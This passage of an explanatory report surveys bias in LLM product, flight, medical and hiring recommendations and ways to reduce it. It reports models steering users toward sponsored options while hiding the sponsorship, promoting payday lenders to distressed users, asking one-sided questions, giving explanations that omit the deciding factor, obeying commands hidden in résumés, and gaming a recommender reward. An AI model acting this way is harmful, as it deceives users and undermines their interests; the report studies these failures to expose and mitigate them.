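Their study also raises the question of whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is personalisation or bias. A viewer who speaks Italian can watch the films without subtitles, so language is directly connected to what the viewer needs. Being a girl has no such connection to action films. The model can only predict that a girl is less likely to enjoy them, and a girl who does enjoy them gets worse recommendations as a result.

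### Guessing from the way someone writes

People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot as "a girl" or "an African". *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) points out that job seekers are especially unlikely to state their gender, but that a model can infer it from details such as pronouns. The user's dialect is another clue and is hard to leave out.

Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, gave six open models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They wrote the questions in Southern American English, Indian English, and a mixture of Hindi and English. Compared with its choices when the question was in Southern American English, Llama 3.1 70B chose an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English, and 3.78 more when it was in Indian English.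 For the smaller Llama model, the differences were 2.54 and 2.09.

Not every model showed this effect. The largest model in the test, GPT-OSS 120B, showed no significant difference between dialects when choosing restaurants, and its smaller version chose slightly fewer Indian restaurants for the Hindi–English questions. The researchers suggest that these models' stronger reasoning helps them recognise the same request in different words.

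The dialect versions of some questions asked for slightly different things. One Southern version asked for "down-home restaurants" and another for a "fill-you-up meal", which both suggest American cooking. The questions also had no version in a more neutral dialect, so the gap could come from Indian English raising the number of Indian restaurants recommended, from Southern English lowering it, or from both.

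The study also did not measure what users wanted, because it had no real users. People who mix Hindi and English may well choose Indian restaurants more often than Southerners do, and recommendations based on this pattern could be right on average. But someone from Delhi who is visiting Atlanta might want to try the local food. That visitor would see about six fewer American restaurants on a list of 20 than a Southerner would, without having said anything about cuisine.

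### Wealth and the price of a flight

An agent with access to someone's email or personal profile has far more information about them than their dialect provides. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what 13 models do with this information when they recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent searched a fixed set of 200 options and recommended five. The flights all ran between Denver and Chicago and cost $91 to $883. Prices and requests were the same for every user, so any difference in the average price of the recommendations had to come from either random variation or what the agent knew about the user.

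Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information suggested flights that were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for low-income users. The gap between the two groups ranged from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $198 for Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 at $92 and Claude Sonnet 5 at $176.

The imbalance was greater when the user expressed no view on price. For flights and insurance, wealthy users' recommendations then rose by 35.9 percentile points in the price ranking, while low-income users' fell by only 2.4, which could have been due to chance. The agents mainly steered wealthy people towards expensive options and did little to help poorer people save. However, if the recommendations made without personal information were already cheap, low-income users' recommendations could not have fallen much, which could explain part of the difference.

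### Reading wealth from an inbox

In another version, the agent had no profile of the user and could learn about them only from ten emails, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" described $847,000 in capital gains in the rich user's inbox and $31,400 in wages in the poor user's.

No model showed a significant gap between the two groups when the agents could see only the subject lines. When they could open every email, the gap for flights averaged about a third of what it was with a full profile. Opus 4.8's gap was $59 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was $91.

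Limiting the agents to two emails widened the gap to $248 for Opus 4.8 and $175 for Gemini. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that reading the other emails dilutes the information about money. Under the limit, Gemini chose the two financial emails in 97% of trials. Giving an agent less access may therefore not help if the agent looks up the user's finances first. Real inboxes contain thousands of messages, few of them as revealing as a tax return, so the size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain.

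### What happened when the researchers hid some details

Priyanshu and colleagues also blocked one attribute at a time in the full profile. The table shows the gap in average flight prices between wealthy and low-income users.

| Information blocked | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| Employment | $117 | $224 | $197 |
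| Health | $92 | $176 | $155 |
| Life events | $113 | $214 | $178 |
| Neighbourhood | $119 | $214 | $178 |

Blocking finances almost eliminated the gap, while blocking anything else left most of it in place or increased it. The increases were sometimes larger for insurance. Blocking employment information raised GPT-5.5's monthly gap from $122 to $171, probably because the financial information then counted for more.

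The disappearance of the gap does not show that hiding users' finances solves the problem. Each wealthy user among the 32 had a low-income counterpart who was the same in the other four respects. There were as many poor executives as rich ones, so the agent could not infer a user's finances from their job. With finances hidden, it received the same information about both members of each pair and had no basis for treating them differently. The gap would have disappeared even if the agent had recommended expensive flights to every executive.

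Executives are usually richer than hourly workers, and people in expensive neighbourhoods are usually richer than people in cheap ones. An agent without access to a user's bank balance could use job and neighbourhood as substitutes. Priyanshu and colleagues reasonably warn about this, but this part of the experiment could not test it, because a test would need users whose jobs, neighbourhoods and finances are related as they are in the population.

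### When adapting to wealth helps the user

A more expensive recommendation can still be good advice. The wealthy users' flights were more often direct, in a better cabin or with a premium airline, and many people who can easily afford these things want them. A low-income student may be glad to see fully funded doctoral programmes first. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that, when a request doesn't mention price, they can't tell from their results whether the users were better or worse off.

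Adapting to a user's wealth is harder to justify when wealth is a poor guide to need. Insurance against a large bill is most valuable to people who couldn't pay it themselves. A wealthy person in good health might sensibly choose a cheap plan with a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before most cover begins. But the agents tended to offer wealthy users lower deductibles and more comprehensive cover, as if people who can afford more insurance also need more.

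When a user asks for the cheapest flight, the agent has no reason to infer what they want from their wealth. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations for this request averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income ones. Both averages had to exceed the $91 fare because the agent had to list five flights, but the same five would have been cheapest for both groups. The $208 difference is therefore a clear preference bias, and it harms the user. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20), so most of their steering occurred when the request left more room for interpretation.

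Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may read "cheapest" as the cheapest option that would suit this user. A price limit is harder to reinterpret, and when the user asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An agent can misuse a user's information even when its advice suits them. Someone who lets an agent read their email to find a meeting time hasn't agreed to let a message about their pension influence which flights they see. They might be happy with the more comfortable seat it recommends but still object to how it chose that seat.

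## What users can see and whether their trust is warranted

Trust, meaning whether people rely on a recommendation, is different from trustworthiness, meaning whether they should. A developer can measure trust by counting how often users follow the advice or come back for more. Measuring trustworthiness is harder because someone has to compare the advice with what users need. If a chatbot became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, users would trust it more without good reason.

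People can adjust their trust sensibly only if they can tell good advice from bad. They can judge this only from the answer itself, the answers they get by asking again, and the reasons the model gives.

### What one answer reveals

A user can check some claims in an answer. If a chatbot calls a $60 backpack waterproof, the manufacturer's page will usually confirm or contradict it. But the user can't see which backpacks the chatbot passed over, or whether it would have chosen this one if it had a different name.

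Even the full conversation may not show whether the advice was good. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* demonstrates this with two simulated users choosing between two pairs of headphones. One pair is more comfortable, the other has a better third feature, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both users truthfully answer comfort, so both get the comfortable pair. This is the right choice for the user who cares most about comfort, but the wrong one for the other user, who cares most about the feature the assistant never mentioned. The two conversations are identical, so a reader couldn't tell which user got bad advice.

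A commercial motive didn't automatically produce such one-sided questions. When the researcher told the assistant that the platform benefited from one product but also told it to stay helpful, none of the 40 recommendations changed. When the assistant was explicitly told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. An LLM judge examined 20 of those recommendations and found all of them consistent with the conversation, including five that left the simulated user clearly worse off.

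The model's stated reasons don't solve this problem because they can be true and still leave out the factor that decided the choice. They left out the influence of doctors' names when those names affected recommendations.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question shows how stable the first answer was. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) used 117 product questions that real people had typed into chatbots. In September 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search each question three times. Google Search sometimes shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its results.

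| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Similarity of products between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Similarity of cited websites between repeats | 0.260 | 0.298 | 0.459 |

The last two rows use Jaccard similarity, the measure that FaiRLLM used to compare lists. At these scores, if every answer named five products, two ChatGPT answers to the same question would typically share one or two of them, and two AI Overviews would share about three. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the comparison counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

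ChatGPT therefore expressed the most personal conviction and gave the least consistent lists. Someone who reads "my pick" might reasonably expect the same pick an hour later. However, the similarity scores cover every product in an answer, so they don't show how often the top pick changed, and a low score could come from changes in the alternatives alone.

Asking the same question three times can expose a strong leaning, because the same brand will keep appearing, but it can't show whether the brand merits the recommendation. Weak leanings take more answers to detect than any user would collect. For example, reliably detecting the 2.5-point advantage that Gillani and Baig found for doctors with female names would take about 4,000 answers for each gender.

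### Cited sources and developer access

The sources cited for a recommendation also vary between models and between repeated askings, even though links to them can make the recommendation look well supported. When ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same question, they shared on average only 5.4% of their cited websites, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. Asking ChatGPT three times instead of once raised the average number of different websites it cited from 2.65 to 5.56.

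Professional reviews and other editorial sites made up 56.7% of the websites that ChatGPT cited but 25.4% of those in AI Overviews, which relied more on forums, shops and manufacturers. Reddit appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews that cited sources. A user who trusts expert reviewers more than forum posts could take this difference into account.

A link lets the user check a claim, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could see more of the process through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build software on a model. A search there returned an average of 37 pages, and the answer cited about three. The other pages may or may not have influenced the recommendation.

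The researchers also tested whether the APIs give the same answers as the consumer versions, which matters because, they note, most research on product recommendations by LLMs uses APIs. They sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing the consumer version's answer. On average, the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT had 12.0% of their cited websites in common, and those of Gemini had 14.8%.

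Chance explains some of that gap, since repeating a request to the consumer version of ChatGPT gave results with only 26.0% in common. Different models could explain more of it, because ChatGPT doesn't tell logged-out users which model they are using, so the researchers had to approximate it. But ChatGPT's API consistently cited manufacturers more often and technology reviewers less often than the consumer version did.

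The comparison covers sources, so the recommended products may have differed less. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a percentage measured through an API applies exactly to the consumer app. The audit is also limited because its questions were short and mostly in English, all the requests came from the Netherlands, and only 134 of the 351 Google searches produced an AI Overview that the researchers could analyse.

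### Relying on a summary

People also rely on chatbots to describe products they are considering. To test the effect of distorted descriptions, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked 70 people to read either customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university describes this as a 32% greater likelihood, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

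An ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had greatly changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. Such examples are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 reviews of electronics. The models turned a negative review into a positive summary 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. They turned a positive review into a neutral summary 6.2% to 21.2% of the time, so a typical distortion would be more likely to put a buyer off.

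The sample was also small, nobody spent any money, and most of the models tested were small or old. The experiment does show that a distorted summary can change what people intend to buy, and someone who reads only the summary can't know what it left out. It doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than a person, because a human summary with the same slant might have been just as persuasive.

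People can also follow a model when they have views of their own. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people who talked to a politically biased model tended to move towards its position, even when that position opposed their own party's. Those who already knew more about AI were less affected, but the relationship was weak.

### Whether shoppers notice a sales pitch

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured whether users notice that a chatbot has a commercial aim. In its e-book experiment, 2,012 people each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five LLMs. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so sponsorship had nothing to do with quality. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books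 it had favoured.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

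The accuracy column gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, compared with 14.6% when the chatbot also hid its intent. The books that suspicious participants named were usually sponsored (80.1% of them in the group without labels or concealment).

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, but this difference could have been due to chance. Accuracy in this group was low, possibly because some people saw the labels but didn't think of openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

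Much of the persuasion came from how the chatbot described the other books. It wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and added caveats to the others far more often. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it may explain why the influence was hard to see, since an exaggerated claim is easier to notice than a dull description of a book the reader might have loved.

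People who used a chatbot rated the experience as more satisfying than people who used the search engine did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept the book before the reveal, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds.

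Shoppers may be more careful with a mattress or a pension than with a cheap e-book. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed the easiest way to check the advice. But a real advertiser could target people already inclined to like its product, which might make the promotion harder to spot.

### When the operator has a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a weaker instruction. Each model acted as a travel assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and its instructions suggested giving those airlines priority without requiring it. The model then recommended either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

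Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. One option was clearly better for most travellers, unlike in a choice between two similar brands.

In another test, the user had already chosen a flight that wasn't sponsored. The models often suggested a sponsored alternative, and on average 65% of those suggestions didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, yet it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time in the second. How often a model fails to disclose sponsorship is therefore a poor guide to how much a sponsor influences its recommendations. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking those facts wouldn't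 have exposed the influence either.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on 12 models. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. Both rates fell to 1% or less when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The researchers' first attempt to measure disclosure wrongly found that only 3% of the suggestions concealed the sponsorship, because the LLM judging them could read the model's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared. When the judge saw only the text meant for the user, the figure was about 70%, so most users would not have learned of the sponsorship.

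### An advert in the model's reading

A sponsor can also influence a model that has not been told to favour it. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by doctors, with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advert just before the case (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advert and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the advert raised the drug's share of responses from zero to 100%.

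The adverts often shifted recommendations between treatments that were all medically appropriate, but didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This fits the pattern in shopping and hiring, where a model's preference mattered most when the options were closely matched. A patient might still pay more for an equally good drug, but the researchers didn't measure costs or health outcomes.

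The models' explanations usually did not reveal the advert's influence. Of the written answers that the researchers checked, 29.9% mentioned the advert, although the models repeated its claims more often than that. A doctor reading an answer that didn't mention the advert would see a sensible treatment and justification.

### Why paid and trained leanings look alike

When a chatbot recommends a brand-name drug, an advert may have influenced it, or it may have favoured that brand since training, as the models in the *Nature Health* study did without any adverts. If the advert never stopped a model from naming the drug, nearly three in four of the answers that named the advertised drug would have named it anyway. A patient who receives one of those answers can't tell whether the advert changed it.

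The choice model from the backpack example shows why. Split an option's bias into a trained part *t* and a paid part *p*, so that

P(*i*) is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ).

The recommendation depends only on the sum of an airline's quality *q*, its trained advantage and the value of its sponsorship. A famous airline with a trained advantage of 1.5 gets the same boost as an unknown airline whose sponsorship is worth 1.5, so a user can't tell from the recommendation which kind of boost it reflects. A user who doesn't know *q* also can't rule out that the airline is simply better.

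Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed. The Mount Sinai team added and removed the advert. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so any preference the models had for particular airlines averaged out. A traveller sees only one answer, produced under instructions the company doesn't publish, and so can't make these comparisons.

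A company can disclose a sponsorship, and US consumer protection law treats a ranking as deceptive if it appears objective but secretly depends on payment. When a model's preference comes from training instead, there is no sponsor to disclose, and the developer may not know the preference exists.

### What developers promise

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts do not influence answers, and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. It also excludes them from conversations about health and politics. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which shows adverts below its answer and introduces them with an "ad voice"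 that explains how they relate to the conversation.

If these systems work as described, the drug experiment doesn't represent them, because its model read the advert before answering. It is more relevant to an agent that reads web pages containing adverts. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that placement alone has little effect compared with persuasive text. If so, Copilot's introductions deserve more scrutiny than the position of its adverts.

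In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the adverts had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is weak evidence that the answers remained independent. Most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was actively selling to them, so trust could easily stay level even if adverts affected the answers.

OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT's answers will remain "independent and unbiased". Keeping advertisers from influencing the answers would make them commercially independent, with *p* equal to zero. It would not change *t*, and most of the leanings that researchers have found in these models appeared without any payment.

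Outsiders could test the claim that ChatGPT's answers are independent of adverts. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off adverts in exchange for fewer messages. Researchers could ask the same questions from similar free accounts with adverts on and off, and count how often each account's answers named brands that were advertising at the time. They would need many repeats, because ChatGPT's product lists vary so much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit can't test the claim, because it used logged-out sessions and made no such comparison.

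European regulators may make this kind of test easier. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must now undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, which could include information that users cannot get from ChatGPT's answers.

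## Ways to reduce the bias and their limits

Independent audits and data access may help researchers find a bias in ChatGPT, but finding a bias doesn't remove it. To reduce it, users can word their requests differently, developers can change the model, and businesses can change the software that selects the model's input. Most of these remedies discard some useful information along with the bias.

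### Warning the model

The easiest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Tang and colleagues tested one with BiasRecBench, in which a weaker option carries a persuasive cue. They instructed the model to evaluate the options independently before considering popularity, check claims of authority, judge quality instead of prestige, and pay equal attention to every position on the list. The table shows how much each cue changed GPT-4o's accuracy, in percentage points.

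| Task and cue | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review, authority | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Paper review, popularity | −8.0 | −4.5 |
| Shopping, authority | −8.5 | −4.5 |
| Shopping, popularity | −19.5 | −8.5 |
| Hiring, authority | −8.5 | −2.0 |
| Hiring, prestigious background | −10.0 | −1.0 |

The warning prevented between 44% and 90% of the loss. It also worked against commands hidden in résumés, such as an order to rank the candidate first. GPT-4o lost 20.5 points to those commands without the warning and none with it.

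Tang and colleagues report only the changes caused by the cues, so their results don't show whether the warning made GPT-4o worse at judging ordinary lists. The warning also named the kinds of cue used in the test. A vaguer instruction may have much less effect, as when Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source.

A warning can also make a model ignore good evidence, such as a real degree from MIT. Another line of the warning instructed the model not to treat system messages or policies as binding. This helps against hidden commands, but it could weaken a sensible rule in a shop's chatbot, such as never recommending a recalled heater.

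### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues tested four requests, each adding no more than 30 tokens to the user's message. One of these, the request for a comparison table, nearly eliminated sponsored flights from the models' recommendations. The accompanying table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
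| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request asked the model for a table and told it to choose by price. The price rule achieved most of the reduction without a table, but the table seems to have helped GPT-4o, which still recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials with the price rule alone. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without the price rule, so they didn't show that a table alone is enough, despite their title, *Just Ask for a Table*.

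An operator's instruction to act in the customer's interest also reduced the bias, but less than the user's request did. It lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. The comparison slightly favors the user's request, because the operator's instruction didn't mention price.

Maier and colleagues did not try any of these requests in their most worrying test. In that test, a user described financial distress, and the operator had told the model to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The software counted any mention of a lender as promotion, even in a warning. The researchers estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but they checked only 30 replies, too few to support such a precise figure.

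A comparison table would probably help less here, because it might identify the cheapest payday loan when the user needs advice to avoid payday loans. Maier and colleagues argue that people in such distress cannot shop around, which leaves the model's safety training as their only protection.

### How an instruction can create a new imbalance

Choosing by price worked in the flight test because the two flights had similar schedules, so the cheaper one was usually better. When options differ in more ways, the same rule can replace the original bias with a bias toward cheaper options.

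The choice model from the backpack example can illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a direct flight, a one-stop flight on a famous airline and a cheap flight with a night in an airport. Their overall quality for this traveller, including price, is 4, 3 and 2. The famous name adds a bias of 1.5 to the one-stop flight, and an instruction to save money adds 4 to the cheapest flight.

| | Direct flight | Famous airline | Cheapest flight |
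|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Name bias | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| Name bias and price instruction | 10% | 16% | 74% |

With the instruction, the model is still 1.6 times as likely to recommend the famous airline as the direct flight, and it now recommends the direct flight, which is the best option, only 10% of the time. Someone who tracked only the famous airline would wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked, because that airline's share fell from 59% to 16%. To restore the balance, the instruction would have to cancel each option's bias, and neither the user nor the model has information on how large those biases are.

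GPT-4 similarly overcorrected when Lichtenberg and colleagues told it to avoid blockbusters. Stating the actual need, such as a direct flight under $700, is safer, but users have to know what they need.

### Retraining on a small set of examples

Developers can change a model's behaviour for everyone, so users don't have to word their requests carefully. OpenAI tried this with GPT-3, using a method called PALMS (Process for Adapting Language Models to Society). Its researchers chose the values they wanted the model to express, fine-tuned it on example answers, and added examples where it still fell short. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reports that fewer than 100 examples improved the model's behaviour, and that the process worked better in larger models.

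*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that this approach takes considerable time, labour and money. It also stresses the need to consider the values of the engineers, the people who write the examples and the people who judge the results. Recommendations raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide which option is correct.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on 50 of their hiring cases and tested them on the other 150. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasoning for the training examples, comparing the candidates' qualifications and explaining why the cue should not count. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

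| Model and cue | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, authority | 71.3% → 78.0% | 68.0% → 76.0% |
| Qwen, prestigious background | 78.7% → 83.3% | 82.0% → 82.0% |
| Qwen, irrelevant remark | 56.0% → 66.7% | 46.7% → 61.3% |
| Qwen, hidden command | 62.0% → 63.3% | 59.3% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek, authority | 81.3% → 82.0% | 68.7% → 76.7% |
| DeepSeek, prestigious background | 79.3% → 82.7% | 76.7% → 82.7% |
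| DeepSeek, irrelevant remark | 73.3% → 76.7% | 60.0% → 60.0% |
| DeepSeek, hidden command | 66.7% → 62.0% | 61.3% → 68.7% |

Some of these gains reflect better hiring decisions in general, not less bias. Qwen's accuracy with the authority cue rose by 8 points, but most of that improvement also appeared without the cue. The cue lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points before training and by 2.0 points after. For DeepSeek, the drop shrank from 12.7 points to 5.3, which is better evidence of reduced bias.

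Other results got worse. An irrelevant remark, such as one about the candidate's charity work, lowered DeepSeek's score by 13.3 points before training and 16.7 after. In the hidden-command test, DeepSeek's accuracy without the command fell by 4.7 points, or seven of the 150 cases. Chance could explain that drop, and it could also explain the smaller gains. The models were trained and tested only on hiring, so a shop couldn't assume that the improvement would carry over to product recommendations. Tang and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use the same technique to train a preference into a model.

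Training can also create bias when developers reward the wrong thing. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines LLMs rewarded with scores from a collaborative filtering system. Part of each item's score is its average across all users, so an LLM can earn more by recommending items with high averages to everyone. After this training, the LLM's recommendations concentrated on fewer items, although the scoring system could still rank items differently for different users when used directly. Experiments on the reward identified the shared average as one of the causes. Removing the average would weaken this incentive, but it would also discard useful information about which items people generally prefer.

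### Switching off biased parts of a model

Developers can also remove biased parts of a finished model without retraining it. *UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding biased attention heads, which pass information between words, and biased feedforward vectors, which are fixed patterns that the model adds in varying amounts. Each component adds to a running total that determines the next token, so researchers can calculate how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question.

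The method runs the model on sample questions and flags a component that meets three conditions:

1. It has a strong effect on the possible answers.
2. It favours some answers over others.
3. Its effect is almost the same whatever the question.

Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to answer A and 1 point to every other answer on every question. It meets all three conditions because it favours A whether or not A is right. Another head adds 3 points to whichever answer fits the question. It also favours one answer each time, but that answer changes with the question, so the method does not change this head. In Llama-2 7B, an older open model, Zhou and colleagues found a head that consistently favoured the first option.

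To set cut-offs for "strong", "favours" and "almost the same", the method tries many combinations on 20 examples of each answer and keeps the one that makes the model's average support for the answers most even. It then sets the flagged components' contributions to zero. Across 12 tests of classification and reasoning, this raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama-2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in the 13B version. However, it slightly lowered the larger model's accuracy at sorting news by topic.

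Zhou and colleagues did not test their method on recommendations. It might reduce position bias, because in a shuffled list the first option should be right as often as the last. Brand bias is harder to reduce this way, because brands don't necessarily deserve equal support on average. A component that steadily supports a reliable manufacturer would look just like one that supports a famous but mediocre one. Users and shops can't apply the method to a commercial model, because they don't have access to its components.

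### Subtracting the unwanted influence

Another approach estimates an unwanted influence's effect on a recommendation and subtracts it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating Propensity Bias of Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* for conventional recommenders that use descriptions of users and items written by GPT-3.5. They wanted to keep the LLM's useful knowledge, such as that a particular book is good, and remove its tendency to describe everyone in generic terms. In one case, the LLM had summarised a reader of thrillers as someone who likes "entertaining" books.

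One method uses a causal model, which assumes that a description affects the recommender both directly and indirectly, through what the LLM identifies as distinctive about a book or reader. The method treats the direct effect as unwanted and subtracts it from the total effect, leaving only the indirect one.

In practice, the system learns a number *c* from purchase records and a multiplier *g*, between 0 and 1, from the LLM's description. During training it uses

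*g* × *c*,

and when it makes recommendations it uses

*g* × *c* − *α* × *g* = *g* × (*c* − *α*),

where *α* controls how much it subtracts. The real system uses lists of numbers, but single numbers show the effect. Suppose *α* is 0.5. A book with a glowing description has a *g* of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.6, and a book with a plainer description has a *g* of 0.6 and a *c* of 0.8. Before the subtraction, the first book leads by 0.54 to 0.48. Afterwards, the second leads by 0.18 to 0.09, because purchase records now count for more.

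On Amazon books, removing the subtraction from the full system lowered the share of readers' actual choices that appeared in the top ten by 1.1% to 12.9%, depending on the recommender. The subtraction therefore improved accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it reduced bias. The causal model also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the descriptions and the purchases, although an author's fame probably does.

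*Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* describes a more recent method, NPRec, which applies the same idea to an LLM that makes the recommendations itself. NPRec first has an LLM write short statements of taste, called guidelines, from many users' histories. A smaller model estimates how well each guideline fits a particular user and film, then repeats the estimate using only the film's popularity. NPRec subtracts a multiple of the second estimate from the first and gives the highest-scoring guidelines to the LLM, which picks from 20 candidates.

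For one 30-year-old farmer, the version without the subtraction chose the guideline "Strong Core in 90s Drama", which was more common than 94% of the others. The full version chose a much rarer guideline about dramas whose heroes overcome social, legal or personal adversity.

With GPT-3.5, the subtraction raised recall (the share of a user's actual choices that the model found) from 0.253 to 0.347 on films. Recall rose less on books, from 0.309 to 0.329, and on CDs, from 0.315 to 0.323. The LLM still sees the candidates' titles, so its own preference for famous films can influence the final choice.

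### Hiding names and shuffling the list

A business that can't change the model can use software to replace names with labels such as "Option 3" and restore them after the model has chosen. When the options are job applicants or doctors, this removes almost no useful information. When they are products, hiding the name also keeps the model from using information it has about the manufacturer's record, so the software should supply the relevant facts, such as warranty terms and complaint rates.

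The details that remain can reveal what the software hides. A paper's wording may identify its author, and a user's job and neighbourhood may suggest how rich they are. Hiding brand names also can't help an obscure brand when the model recommends products from memory, because there is no list to remove the names from.

Shuffling the options for each user spreads the advantage of a good position across suppliers. It doesn't reliably help the individual user, whose answer still depends partly on where the best option appears in the list. Asking the model several times with different orders and combining the answers helps more, but each extra request takes time and costs money.

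Shuffling also discards any information in the original order, which may be why it lowered *Chat-REC*'s score. If a conventional recommender made the list, showing the recommender's score beside each item could preserve that information, but it would also preserve any popularity bias in the scores.

### Checking requirements before comparing options

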